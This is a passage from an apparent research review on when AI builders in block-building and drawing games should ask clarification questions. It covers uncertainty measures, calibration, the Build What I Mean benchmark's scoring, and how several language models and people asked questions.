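Language models have also removed the need for a fixed list of questions. In *Training Multi-Modal LLMs through Dialogue Planning for HRI*, Hromei, Borazio and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list what is missing from a command in an IGLU-like world and then ask about each item. For "Add some blocks above the easternmost purple column", the list contains the number, colour, arrangement and direction of the blocks, followed by a confirmation.

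Two people who had read the intended result answered the model's questions in 40 conversations. With the list, conversations averaged 11.6 turns, compared with 12.5 without it, and people rated the relevance of the model's messages 4.25 out of 5 rather than 3.13. If both sides' messages count as turns, the user still typed about six messages for one command. Hromei and colleagues did not have the model place any blocks, so their experiment measures some of the effort that questions require of the user, but not whether asking them improves the build.

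*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a different method to teach a model which questions are worth asking, in tasks outside Minecraft. It rewards a question according to how far the reply moves a separate, unchanging model towards the correct answer, whereas Mehta and colleagues' test for confusion counted a large change in any direction, even for the worse. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward from a table covering two years. An untrained model asks for "more context", gets the same request back and answers wrongly. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

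## Whether a builder's own uncertainty marks unclear instructions

Mehta and colleagues' builder asked a question when a hint changed its build. Most neural builders have a more direct signal of uncertainty, because they compute a probability for every possible move before choosing one. A builder could ask whenever no move is much more probable than the rest. This requires no recorded human questions, whereas Shi and colleagues' classifier learned when to ask from the moments when people had asked. But people often guessed at unclear instructions instead of asking, and the instructions that confuse a person may not be the ones that confuse the program.

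### Probability, entropy and calibration

In the invented round, the architect has typed "put a row of three next to the tower" without naming a colour. Suppose the builder gives the first block a probability of 0.5 for red, 0.25 for blue, 0.25 for yellow and 0 for the other three colours. These are predictive probabilities, the chances a program assigns to each choice given the conversation and the world state. For a whole row, the program multiplies the probabilities of its steps:

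p(row) = p(first block) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two)

Once one red block is placed, the builder might give red a probability of 0.98 for each of the next two. The red row then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.48, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the first block. Researchers often report the negative log-likelihood, −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. With logarithms to base 2, the red row's value is 1.06 bits.

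Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all the options:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

For the first block, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. Six equally likely colours would give 2.58 bits. If the architect had written "yellow", and the builder gave yellow 0.95 and every other colour 0.01, the entropy would be 0.40 bits. A builder that asks whenever entropy exceeds 1 bit would ask about the original instruction and carry out the clearer one. (Some researchers use natural logarithms and call the unit a nat. One bit is 0.69 nats.)

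Such a threshold works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. A builder is well calibrated if about 90% of the choices to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out right, and likewise for other values. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group the choices by probability and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (choices in group / all choices) × |share right − average probability|

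Suppose a builder makes twenty colour choices. It gives ten of them a probability of 0.9 and gets six right, and gives the other ten 0.5 and gets four right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.20. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.29. Lower is better for both.

A well-calibrated builder can still be useless at deciding when to ask. If it gives every choice a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, its ECE is 0, but it is equally uncertain about every instruction. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well uncertainty separates unclear instructions from clear ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unclear instruction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

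### The 2023 test on Minecraft dialogues

Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, applied this idea to the building game. They trained builders on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and on the single instructions from IGLU, using only instructions that a person had acted on. Each builder was a copy of T5-small, a small version of the language model in the IGLU baseline, and wrote its moves as the same kind of short commands. They expected the builders to be more uncertain about instructions that had led people to ask questions, because those instructions would look unfamiliar.

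They combined ten builders into an ensemble, which averages the members' probabilities at every step. Five started from the pretrained T5-small and five from random weights, to make them differ more. If half the members put all their probability on red and half put it all on yellow, the average is an even split, although no single member's prediction is uncertain.

The first test of the method used a much simpler game. A listener sees two objects, each with a colour and a shape, and one word that refers to one of them. "Triangle" is clear for a yellow circle and a yellow triangle, but "yellow" fits both. The listeners had trained only on clear words and got all of them right. On ambiguous words they could do no better than 50%, and the ideal response was to give each object a probability of 0.5, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 nats. The ensemble scored 0.71. A single network scored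 1.71, about what it would get by giving one object a probability of 0.97 every time and being wrong half the time.

Results in the building game were much weaker. The test compared points where the human builder acted with those where the builder asked what an instruction meant. Builders acted at 1,827 points and asked at 177 in the corpus, and acted at 584 and asked at 83 in a set of IGLU games. The table gives the AUROC of each uncertainty measure.

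| Uncertainty measure | IGLU, ensemble | IGLU, single builder | Corpus, ensemble | Corpus, single builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the best build | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gap between the two best builds | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Entropy over the five best builds | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Average entropy at each step | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement among ensemble members | 0.63 | n/a | 0.59 | n/a |

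No measure was best on both sets, and the highest score was 0.65. If the uncertainty scores for both kinds of instruction follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 177 human questions would also trigger about 535 questions at points where the person had simply built. About one in seven of the builder's questions would then match a human one, compared with one in eleven if it asked at random. Shi and colleagues' classifier matched one in three on a slightly different set of questions, but it had been trained on when humans asked, which is also what the test measures.

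The labels explain part of the weak result, because people also built at the points that Jayannavar and colleagues' reviewers found unclear, about a quarter of the total. A perfect detector of unclear instructions would give those points high uncertainty too, so it would score roughly 0.87 instead of 1. The actual score of 0.65 is still much lower.

Calibration helped a little. The ensemble and its strongest member built about equally well, with F1 scores between 0.34 and 0.36, but the ensemble had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.30 compared with 0.36 on the corpus), which Naszádi and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. The ensemble also separated the two kinds of instruction better, by 0.02 to 0.07 on every measure that both could use. These gains are small, given that the ensemble runs ten builders instead of one. Negative log-likelihood also depends on accuracy, and the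 researchers report no ECE, so the effect of calibration alone is hard to isolate.

### Removing one detail at a time

The researchers then took clear instructions from the IGLU games and changed one thing each time. They deleted the colour or the number of blocks from the instruction, or recoloured the blocks on the board that it referred to, for example from red to purple, so that "the red ones" no longer matched anything. The number of earlier turns and the size of the existing structure stayed the same, so neither could explain a rise in uncertainty. The table shows how often the edited version produced higher uncertainty than the original, with chance at 50%.

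| Edit | Ensemble, average over the whole output | Ensemble, best targeted measure | Single builder, same targeted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour deleted | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Number deleted | 79% | 88% | 63% |
| Referenced blocks given a different colour | 66% | 83% | 56% |

The best measures used only the part of the output that the edit should affect. For a missing colour, they used the predicted colours, and for a missing number, the point after the first action, where the builder either starts another action or stops. This helps a builder choose what to ask as well as when, because one with high entropy only over colour could ask "What colour?" However, the researchers picked the best measures using the same pairs they report results on, so those percentages are probably somewhat high.

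A missing or mismatched detail therefore raises uncertainty in the expected place. But a builder in a real game sees each instruction without a clearer version to compare it with. Uncertainty varied so much among clear instructions that no single threshold could separate them from unclear ones.

### Longer conversations raise uncertainty

The builder's uncertainty depended most on the length of its input (the conversation so far plus the description of the blocks already in place). Uncertainty rose steadily over a game even when the human builder understood every step and never asked anything. This is partly reasonable, because the builder also made more mistakes on much longer inputs. But for inputs of fewer than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), its entropy rose with length while its F1 stayed nearly constant.

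A fixed threshold that suited the first few turns would therefore make the builder ask too many questions near the end, while one that suited the end would make it fail to ask about a missing colour at the start. A natural correction is to compare each instruction's entropy with the usual entropy for an input of that length, but Naszádi and colleagues did not test one.

Their builder never asked a question either, but they proposed using its uncertainty to trigger questions in future work. They also warned that larger models trained on more data tend to be better calibrated, and that other ways of describing the board might give different results. T5-small got most blocks wrong even on clear instructions, so these results are best treated as historical, and newer models need their own tests.

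### Questions driven by uncertainty in a drawing game

Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, did let a program ask questions, but in a drawing game called CoDraw instead of Minecraft. The roles are split as in the Minecraft task, with a Teller who can see a target picture and a Drawer who can't. The Drawer picks from 58 pieces of clip art, such as a tree or a bear, and sets the position, size and direction of each piece used. A typical picture has six pieces, and the dataset contains about 10,000 games between people.

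The researchers first checked whether a program's uncertainty could predict when human Drawers asked questions. They used average precision, which is higher when the moments ranked most likely to bring a question do bring one. The uncertainty of a trained Drawer program scored 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random scores. Its uncertainty about which clip art to draw helped significantly, but its uncertainty about size, direction and position did not. Even a separate network trained on the human questions reached only 0.35.

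Human Drawers were hard to predict partly because they disagreed about when to ask. In 2,274 games, the Teller's first message named a piece of clip art without giving its size. Drawers asked a question after 23% of these messages, but asked about size after only about 6%. When the first message omitted the position, they asked for it about 24% of the time. Drawers who didn't ask guessed or waited for the Teller to write more.

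Testoni and Fernández then let the program ask one kind of question, "what size is the ___?", about up to two objects at a time, and software supplied the true answer. They compared several rules for when to ask. In the table, questions per game for the entropy rules are the share of games with a question multiplied by the average number of questions in those games. Similarity to the target picture is scored from 0 to 5, and human players score 4.42.

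| When the program asks about size | Sizes right | Similarity | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 | 0 |
| Where a human asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 | not given |
| Where a network trained on human questions predicts one | 80.1% | 3.34 | 1.5 |
| Size entropy above 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 | 1.05 |
| Size entropy above 0.7 | 86.0% | 3.39 | 2.28 |
| Size entropy above 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 | 3.51 |

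At an entropy threshold of 1.1, the program asked fewer questions than the network trained on human timing and gained more from them. (The entropy over three sizes is at most 1.58 bits, or 1.10 nats, so the thresholds are presumably in bits.) The network's questions helped no more than the same number asked on random turns. Asking when the humans had asked barely changed the program's accuracy, perhaps because the program had already guessed those sizes correctly and was unsure about others.

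The benefit per question fell quickly. The first 1.05 questions per game raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, the next 1.23 added 3.6, and another 1.23 added only 1.3. A Teller who has to answer every question might prefer the highest threshold. Overall similarity rose only slightly in every version, because size is only one of several attributes in the score. Asking about direction as well raised the similarity score to 3.46.

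Questions also improved calibration. The program's ECE for sizes fell from 0.10 without questions to 0.05 at the lowest threshold, and its Brier score fell from 0.36 to 0.28. Some improvement is expected, since an answered question puts the right size in the program's input.

The researchers chose size because every object has one and software can answer questions about it in a single word. They note that position is much harder to put into words. In Minecraft, the closest match to size is colour, which was also the missing detail that Naszádi and colleagues' builder detected best. Entropy-driven questions about colour are therefore the most likely to work in Minecraft, though neither study tried them there.

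### Newer language models

With language models, another way to measure uncertainty is to ask for a rating. Before letting models ask questions, Bila and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 build small structures from text and rate from 1 to 4 how sure they were of each build. On complete instructions, the models were right more than 95% of the time and their average ratings were above 3.85. They gave lower ratings when the instruction left out a colour or a number.

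That result is much clearer than T5-small's, but the choice of models favoured it. The researchers chose models whose ratings had already dropped on unclear instructions in a pilot. They left out Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, which built about as accurately but gave nearly everything the top rating. Each instruction also came with one or two sentences of context, whereas an instruction in the corpus may depend on much earlier messages.

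Outside Minecraft, models' questions are only loosely linked to their uncertainty. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models three grids of colours and a person's description of one of them. They sampled each model's choice five times and measured its confidence as the share of matching answers. GPT-5-mini was right 91% of the time with 99% confidence. When the prompt told it to ask if it was uncertain, it asked questions on about 13% of the items. These were harder for it, as it had been right on only 71% of them without the option to ask. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions on about 24% of items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the choice. Its accuracy on those items was slightly lower after a person answered, at 74% compared with 78%.

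### Sure of a wrong default

A builder can also be confident about a detail that the architect never gave. In the invented round, suppose the builder has learned from many games that a new row usually repeats the last colour. It might give red a probability of 0.95 and every other colour 0.01. The entropy is 0.40 bits, the same as when the architect has written "yellow", so no entropy threshold could separate the two cases. If the row should be yellow, the builder will place three wrong blocks without asking.

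Bila and colleagues tested a similar case with two speakers who sometimes left out details. The usual inference from context was always right for one speaker, but gave the wrong structure for two thirds of the other's incomplete instructions. The models saw the right structure after each attempt, but Claude still made the usual inference 92.4% of the time with the second speaker. Its ratings on incomplete instructions were only 0.1 points lower with that speaker than with the first, while GPT-5.1's were 0.6 points lower and Gemini's were 0.28 points lower.

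Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar problem with look-alike objects. A human helper told a model which of 24 puzzle pieces to place, and the researchers had the model assign each piece a probability. When they made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 16 pieces. When they added pieces resembling the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy hardly changed, because the model often gave a single look-alike almost as much probability as it had given the right piece.

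Calibration also depended on how the researchers measured the model's confidence. GPT-4.1's probabilities for the pieces it placed averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its placements were right, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. Its stated beliefs had an ECE of 0.15. The two measures were about equally poor at identifying wrong placements, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65, so better calibration didn't make the model much better at choosing when to ask.

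Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether such a signal helps a person. Participants who read only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements. This fell to 36% when the messages described moves precisely and expressed doubt about some of the moves the researchers knew to be wrong. When the model's entropy determined which moves to express doubt about, participants made no better decisions. On the turns in that study, entropy predicted errors at or barely above chance, so the experiment mostly confirms that putting a poor signal into words doesn't improve it.

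### Unsure about a clear instruction

The opposite error occurs when a builder is uncertain about a clear instruction because it reasons poorly about space. If the architect types "put a yellow row of three on the ground, starting at the tower's right side and running away from it", the builder may spread its probabilities over several cells. Asking a question would then make the architect repeat information already in the instruction. Llama 3 made spatial mistakes like this on Madge and Poesio's simple instructions, confusing north with south.

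In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, GPT-4o-mini chooses where on the ground each block goes, and a fixed rule determines its height. Blocks in the *Build What I Mean* benchmark always rest on the ground or on another block, so the height follows from what is already there. The full program built 94.6% of the benchmark's structures correctly. It built 76.7% without its clarification questions, and 65.9% with the questions but without the height rule. Height errors did more damage than missing details, and no answer from an architect would have fixed them.

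That program decides when to ask about a colour or a number by checking whether the instruction names it and whether the context supplies it, not by using the model's uncertainty. This check can catch a gap that the model would have filled confidently, but only if the programmers expected that kind of gap.

### Evidence that would separate the two

One attempt to separate the causes divides uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from the input itself, such as an ambiguous phrase, and epistemic, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. In an ensemble, the entropy of the members' averaged prediction estimates the total uncertainty, the average of their individual entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part. If all ten builders in an ensemble give red and yellow a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five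 are certain of red and five of yellow, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

Separating uncertainty caused by unclear instructions from uncertainty caused by a lack of skill has not worked well so far. Testoni and Fernández tried this and predicted human questions no better than before. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that standard uncertainty measures, even combined, do not distinguish the two kinds, but that adding a separate prediction of whether the input is ambiguous makes a model's errors easier to predict. A builder that has never trained on unclear instructions may react to one as unfamiliar input, so a missing colour would show up as epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to mean a lack of skill.

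*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach, prompting a model to give separate ratings for its confidence in the next action and for how unclear the request is. The method did well on tests with deliberately unclear requests, though the paper describes it as a proof of concept. With separate ratings, a builder that finds the request clear but is unsure where to put the block could work on the geometry instead of asking.

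Answering the builder's question and measuring its uncertainty again would give more convincing evidence. If its entropy over colours falls from 1.5 bits to 0.4 after the architect types "yellow", and the row comes out right, the instruction was unclear. If the builder still hesitates between cells after a full and truthful description, the problem is its spatial reasoning. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) similarly separates software agents' uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty that would remain once the goal was clear, and has the agents ask the user only about the goal.

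A builder that confidently fills in a missing detail shows no uncertainty, so these cases need a different test. Researchers would have to include incomplete instructions whose usual reading is wrong and check the builder's confidence on those separately. Reviewers, not the original players, would have to decide which instructions are incomplete, because a player who guessed leaves no record of doubt.

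Jayannavar and colleagues' review of the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus provides much of what such a test needs, because it set aside 418 building points as unclear and kept 1,155 as clear. A researcher could record a current model's uncertainty at each point, let it build, then truthfully fill in every open detail and let it build again from the same point. A question would be worth asking wherever the first build is wrong and the second is right. The recorded uncertainty would be a good guide to when to ask only if it were higher at those points than at the rest.

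## Build What I Mean: a benchmark that charges for questions

Bila and colleagues turned their test with two speakers into *Build What I Mean*, a benchmark in which the builder can either infer a missing colour or number from context or lose points by asking about it. Unlike the builders in the IGLU experiments, this builder knows before it starts how many points it will lose for asking a question.

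### From pictures to blocks

The benchmark grew out of an experiment on people. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues showed 96 online participants three pictures at a time and a message from a partner that named a shape or a colour. Participants also saw the four messages the partner could have sent, and had to pick the picture the partner meant.

Suppose two of the pictures are a green square and a blue square. The partner can send "blue" but not "green", and sends "square". A partner who meant the blue square could have sent the clearer message "blue", so "square" probably means the green one. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic, because the listener uses the situation as well as the words.

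Each participant played with two partners. One chose messages with this reasoning in mind, while the other picked at random among the messages that were true of the picture. Even from the random partner, "square" meant the green square two times in three, because it was the only message that partner could send for the green square, and the partner sent it for the blue square only half the time.

Participants saw the correct picture after each choice. They mostly kept to the pragmatic reading with both partners, but over the rounds their confidence grew with the careful partner and fell with the random one. The researchers predicted that in a natural conversation, lower confidence would lead listeners to ask for clarification.

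The group then moved the experiment to block building, and the benchmark uses the same instructions. Its two architects are "Pragmatic Pia", who leaves out a colour or a number only when the builder can recover it from context, and "Literal Lisa", who sometimes leaves one out when the context points to the wrong answer. As described in the first section, the context implies that a new part has the same colour and size as the part built just before it. In one of Lisa's instructions, the builder adds a green block to another green block and then has to "stack 3 blocks immediately to the left of these". The obvious choice, three green blocks, is wrong. Everything Pia and Lisa do state is true.

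Each speaker gives 20 instructions in a row. Eight are complete, six lack a colour and six lack a number. The usual inference is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions, but for only four of Lisa's 12. Bila and colleagues kept those four because builders who found Lisa deliberately unhelpful might have given up on context altogether or invented their own rules.

### The rules

The builder is a language model that works only with text. It receives a few sentences of instruction and the coordinates of any blocks already on the grid, which is 9 by 9 cells and five high. It replies with the colour and coordinates of every block that should be on the grid. It earns 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for an incorrect one, and a single misplaced block makes a structure incorrect.

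The builder can ask one question per instruction and loses 5 points if it does. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes the answer. After each build, the builder sees whether it was right and what its score is, so it can learn which speaker's omissions it can safely fill in. A session has 40 instructions, 20 from each speaker, and a message announces the change of speaker. The prompt explains the scoring but does not indicate that one speaker is more reliable.

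In an example from the paper, Pia asked for a red stack of three blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked how high the yellow stack should be, learned that it was three blocks, and built it correctly for a net 5 points. Copying the red stack's height without asking would have earned 10.

### The break-even probability

Paul Whitten, Li-Jen Chen and Sharath Baddam of Rockwell Automation, an industrial automation company, used these rules to decide when their own builder should ask. Their paper, *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, compares the expected score of each choice. Let p be the chance of building correctly from a guess and a the chance of building correctly after an answer:

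Guessing: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Asking: 10a − 10(1 − a) − 5 = 20a − 15

Guessing and asking have the same expected score when p = a − 0.25, so a question raises the expected score only if the answer raises the chance of a correct build by more than 25 percentage points. If the answer always leads to a correct build, a is 1 and the break-even value of p is 0.75. A builder that is 80% sure should then guess (an expected 6 points, against 5 for asking), and one that is 70% sure should ask (5 points, against 4 for guessing).

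Whitten and colleagues found that their rules for guessing a missing number were right about 65% of the time. Such a guess is worth 3 points on average, and a question with a reliable answer is worth 5, so they programmed the builder to ask. But when it asked generic questions such as "How many blocks should be in the stack?", 23% of the answers were wrong. If every wrong answer led to a wrong build, at most 77% of the builds were correct, and asking was worth at most 0.4 points, less than guessing. Asking beats a 65% guess only if the answers lead to a correct build more than 90% of the time.

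The 65% figure also averages over two very different speakers. Under the benchmark's design, the usual inference is right for 16 of every 24 incomplete instructions, or 67%, close to what Whitten and colleagues measured. The table shows the average points for each choice when the builder knows who is speaking and when it does not.

| Speaker | Chance that the usual inference is right | Guess | Ask, all answers right | Ask, 23% of answers wrong |
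|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 1.00 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Lisa | 0.33 | −3.3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.67 | 3.3 | 5 | 0.4 |

A builder that knows the speakers should never ask Pia and always ask Lisa, even if nearly a quarter of the answers are wrong. If a builder can't tell the speakers apart, it should ask both, but only if the answers are reliable.

The builder's worst option is to distrust Lisa without asking and choose a colour other than the obvious one. If the obvious colour is wrong two thirds of the time and the other five colours are equally likely, a random pick from those five is right only 13% of the time and loses 7.3 points on average.

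The builder should be able to tell Pia from Lisa quickly. The usual inference never fails with Pia, so one failure identifies Lisa, unless the builder itself misplaced a block. Bila and colleagues used four versions of the session, giving each model 160 instructions, 96 of them incomplete. The next table shows what several strategies would earn over those 160 instructions if the builder placed every block as it meant to and all answers were right.

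| Strategy | Correct structures | Questions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the usual inference | 128 | 0 | 960 |
| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 160 | 96 | 1,120 |
| Infer until a speaker's first surprise, then always ask that speaker | 156 | about 42 | about 1,309 |
| Know from the start to ask only Lisa | 160 | 48 | 1,360 |

The simple rule of trusting a speaker until the inference fails comes within about 50 points of the best possible score, at the cost of one wrong build per session. (This assumes that Lisa's instructions come in random order.)

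### How the models asked

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column below applies the scoring rules to the models' reported accuracy and number of questions.

| Builder | Questions to Pia, per 20 instructions | Questions to Lisa, per 20 instructions | Correct structures | Points over 160 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 735 |
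| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 665 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 900 |

GPT-5.1 asked Pia one question and Lisa none in 160 instructions. Yet in the previous section's rating experiment, its confidence with Lisa had dropped more than the other two models' had. It had the information it needed to ask Lisa, and Bila and colleagues describe the result as a gap between judgement and action.

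GPT-5.1 also fell short of the 80% accuracy a builder would get by always making the usual inference, possibly because it sometimes abandoned that inference without asking. In the rating experiment, it chose something else for 21% of Lisa's incomplete instructions, compared with 2% of Pia's, and many of those choices were guesses at a different colour or height.

If all of Gemini's questions were about incomplete instructions, it asked about 95 of the 96. It built 20 more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but finished 70 points behind, because it lost 475 points for asking questions. It still built 23 structures wrong, which is surprising given how often it asked. If Gemini handled complete instructions as well as in the rating experiment, it got about three of the 64 complete ones wrong and about 20 of the 96 incomplete ones, even after asking. That puts a at 0.79, and each question gained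 it less than 1 point instead of 5. The errors after asking may have come from wrong answers to its questions, mistakes in placing the blocks, or both.

Claude asked Pia 34 questions and Lisa 38, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude had the best score of the three, but a builder that never asked questions and had perfect placement would have scored 60 points more.

The models were good at deciding what to ask. Of their 168 questions, 164 were about the missing colour or number, and the other four were about position. For example, when an instruction mentioned blue blocks without giving a number, Claude asked, "How many blue blocks should be in the blue stack?" Claude and Gemini also recognised when information was missing, since they asked almost only about incomplete instructions. But they still asked when the speaker had shown that the gap was safe to fill.

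At the end of a session, each model compared the two speakers. All three described Pia's instructions as easier to follow and wrongly concluded that Lisa left out more information, though both speakers left out the same amount. A model that acted on this mistake would still have been right to ask Lisa questions more often than Pia.

### How people asked

People in the building experiment could also ask questions, but half of them never did. The other 40 asked Lisa 297 questions and Pia 220, which is 37.1% and 27.5% of the instructions. They asked Lisa about 35% more often than Pia, compared with 12% for Claude and 2% for Gemini. This fits the earlier prediction that people ask more when a speaker has made them less confident.

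Bila and colleagues contrast this with the models' failure to take the speaker into account, but people were also far from the best strategy. Those who asked questions still asked more than five per 20 instructions of a speaker who never misled them. The comparison also leaves out the people who never asked, who behaved much like GPT-5.1. People lost no points for a question, only the time to type it, so their results can't show what they would do if each question lost them 5 points, half the reward. That penalty would turn a harmless, cautious question to Pia into a mistake.

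People and models also differed in how they moved from one speaker to the next. In the rating experiment, Gemini guessed a great deal with Lisa and kept some of its distrust when Pia took over, which Bila and colleagues call atypical of people. However, Mayn (2026) found in the dissertation *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* that people adjust quickly to a particular speaker but differ in how readily they generalise to another.

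### A program that asked every time

Whitten and colleagues' program uses fixed rules, rather than a plain prompt, to detect a missing colour or number and to work out the height of each block. It can ask only one question, so it asks about colour first, because rules can prevent a wrong number more easily than a wrong colour. If a number is still missing, the program guesses it.

Fifteen more rules add a correction to the prompt when an instruction contains wording that GPT-4o-mini, the model that plans the build, often misreads, such as "each end" or "in front of". Another part of the program checks the finished plan for known mistakes. To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed one part at a time and ran the benchmark's 160 instructions seven times on each reduced version.

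| Version | Correct structures |
|---|---|
| Full program | 94.6% |
| Without the height rule | 65.9% |
| Without questions | 76.7% |
| Without the 15 wording rules | 83.3% |
| Without the rule for skipping occupied cells | 90.7% |
| Without the plan checker | 94.0% |

Removing the questions lowered accuracy by 17.9 percentage points, more than removing anything else except the height rule. But accuracy does not include the points deducted for questions, and the scores, which do, are less impressive. The paper reports scores for four versions: 947 points for the full program, 810 with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, 993 with Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and 29 without the height rule. Given each version's accuracy, its score implies about 96 questions in 160 instructions, for a deduction of 480 points.

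Asking questions produced about 29 more correct structures, each worth 20 points more than an incorrect one, for a gain of about 573 points. After the 480 points deducted for asking, about 93 remain, or roughly 1 point per question. This assumes that the version without questions asked nothing, which would give it about 854 points. Asking raised the share of correct builds among the 96 incomplete instructions by about 30 percentage points, only slightly more than the 25 needed to break even.

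The benchmark also has exactly 96 incomplete instructions, so the program apparently asked about every one, whoever had written it. Questions to Pia therefore used 240 of its 480 points. The version without questions built 76.7% of the structures correctly, close to the 80% that the usual inference allows, so it probably inferred Pia's missing details well. Asking only Lisa could have saved up to 240 points, more than twice what all the questions gained.

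Whitten and colleagues compare their program with the best rival on the benchmark's public leaderboard, a GPT-4o system that keeps a model of each speaker and asks questions selectively. In a single run, the rival built 76.3% of the structures correctly and scored 765, which implies that it asked only 15 questions. Whitten and colleagues' program would have earned roughly 854 points without asking any, so the rival's selective questions didn't make up for its weaker building. Claude Opus 4.5 is a closer rival than the leaderboard entry, since it reached 89.4% and about 900 points with only the benchmark's prompt.

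One row of their comparison doesn't fit the scoring rules. It lists a baseline program that always gives the same reply at 26.9% correct and −345 points. With 43 structures right and 117 wrong, the program should have −740 points, and any questions would lower that further. Bila and colleagues publish the same rules, so a misreading doesn't explain the difference. It is also hard to see how a single reply could be right for a quarter of the instructions. The row may come from a run with different settings, and it is safer to ignore it.

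### Wrong answers from the architect

When the builder asks a question, the architect, a language model, receives the coordinates of the target structure but not the instruction that prompted the question. If the target has a green stack of four and a blue stack of three, "How many blocks should be in the stack?" has two possible answers. Whitten and colleagues changed the builder so that its questions name the colour of the blocks. The architect can then count the blue blocks in its list, although this would still fail if both stacks were blue.

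Even so, wrong answers remained the largest cause of failure. In 12 runs of the full program, 104 of 1,920 structures were wrong. Whitten and colleagues trace 57 of these (54.8%) to answers that gave the wrong colour. In another 25 the builder made spatial mistakes, and in 22 it assigned colours to the wrong positions.

At 96 questions a run, the 57 failures mean that about 5% of questions got a wrong answer that led to a wrong build. Each failure turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 10, for a total of 95 points lost per run. Asking gained about that much overall, so an architect that always answered correctly would have roughly doubled the benefit.

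Whitten and colleagues describe 97.6% as the highest accuracy any builder could reach, given the architect's errors. By their own counts, that limit is 97.0%, because the architect made 57 mistakes. The 97.6% figure is what their program would reach if the architect were perfect and the program still made its own 47 mistakes.

The builder also has some control over the architect's errors. A builder that stopped asking Pia would avoid every wrong answer given in her name. If it did ask her, it could ignore any answer that contradicts the usual inference, which is always right for Pia. The same check would do harm with Lisa, because an answer from her that contradicts the inference is usually correct. Whitten and colleagues leave detecting wrong answers to future work.

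Human architects make different mistakes. A person who has just typed the instruction knows which stack the question is about, so they are less likely to give a wrong count, but their answer can be unclear. In either case, a is less than 1, which lowers the break-even probability. A builder whose questions lead to a correct build 90% of the time should guess whenever it is more than 65% sure.

### How far the results carry over

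Whitten and colleagues wrote their 15 wording rules after studying the program's failures on this benchmark's instructions, and they made three the default number because it was the most common answer there. The 94.6% therefore partly measures how well they fitted the program to one set of instructions. The 12 runs varied little (standard deviation 0.72 percentage points), but this shows only that GPT-4o-mini gave consistent results on the same material. The researchers write that they don't know how well the rules cover other instructions.

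The rules depended less on the model. Nemotron-3 reached 96.0% with the same prompts and no adjustments, slightly better than GPT-4o-mini. The larger GPT-4o reached only 90.3%, possibly because the researchers had developed the prompts on GPT-4o-mini.

They also ran a test on 500 tasks from the IGLU data. GPT-4o-mini's average block F1 was 0.723 when it wrote out full coordinates and 0.798 when the fixed rule worked out the heights. The gain is reliable (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.101) but modest compared with the spread between tasks. The program ran without its wording rules, plan checker or questions, so the test supports the height rule but gives no evidence that the program's way of asking questions would work elsewhere. The researchers also chose only tasks that obey gravity, while more than half of the target structures in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contain floating blocks.

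The OpenAI models in Whitten and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the three that Bila and colleagues tested date from 2025. Newer models may place blocks more accurately and adapt better to a speaker. The architect is also a 2024 model, and a stronger one would probably make questions more valuable even with the same builder.

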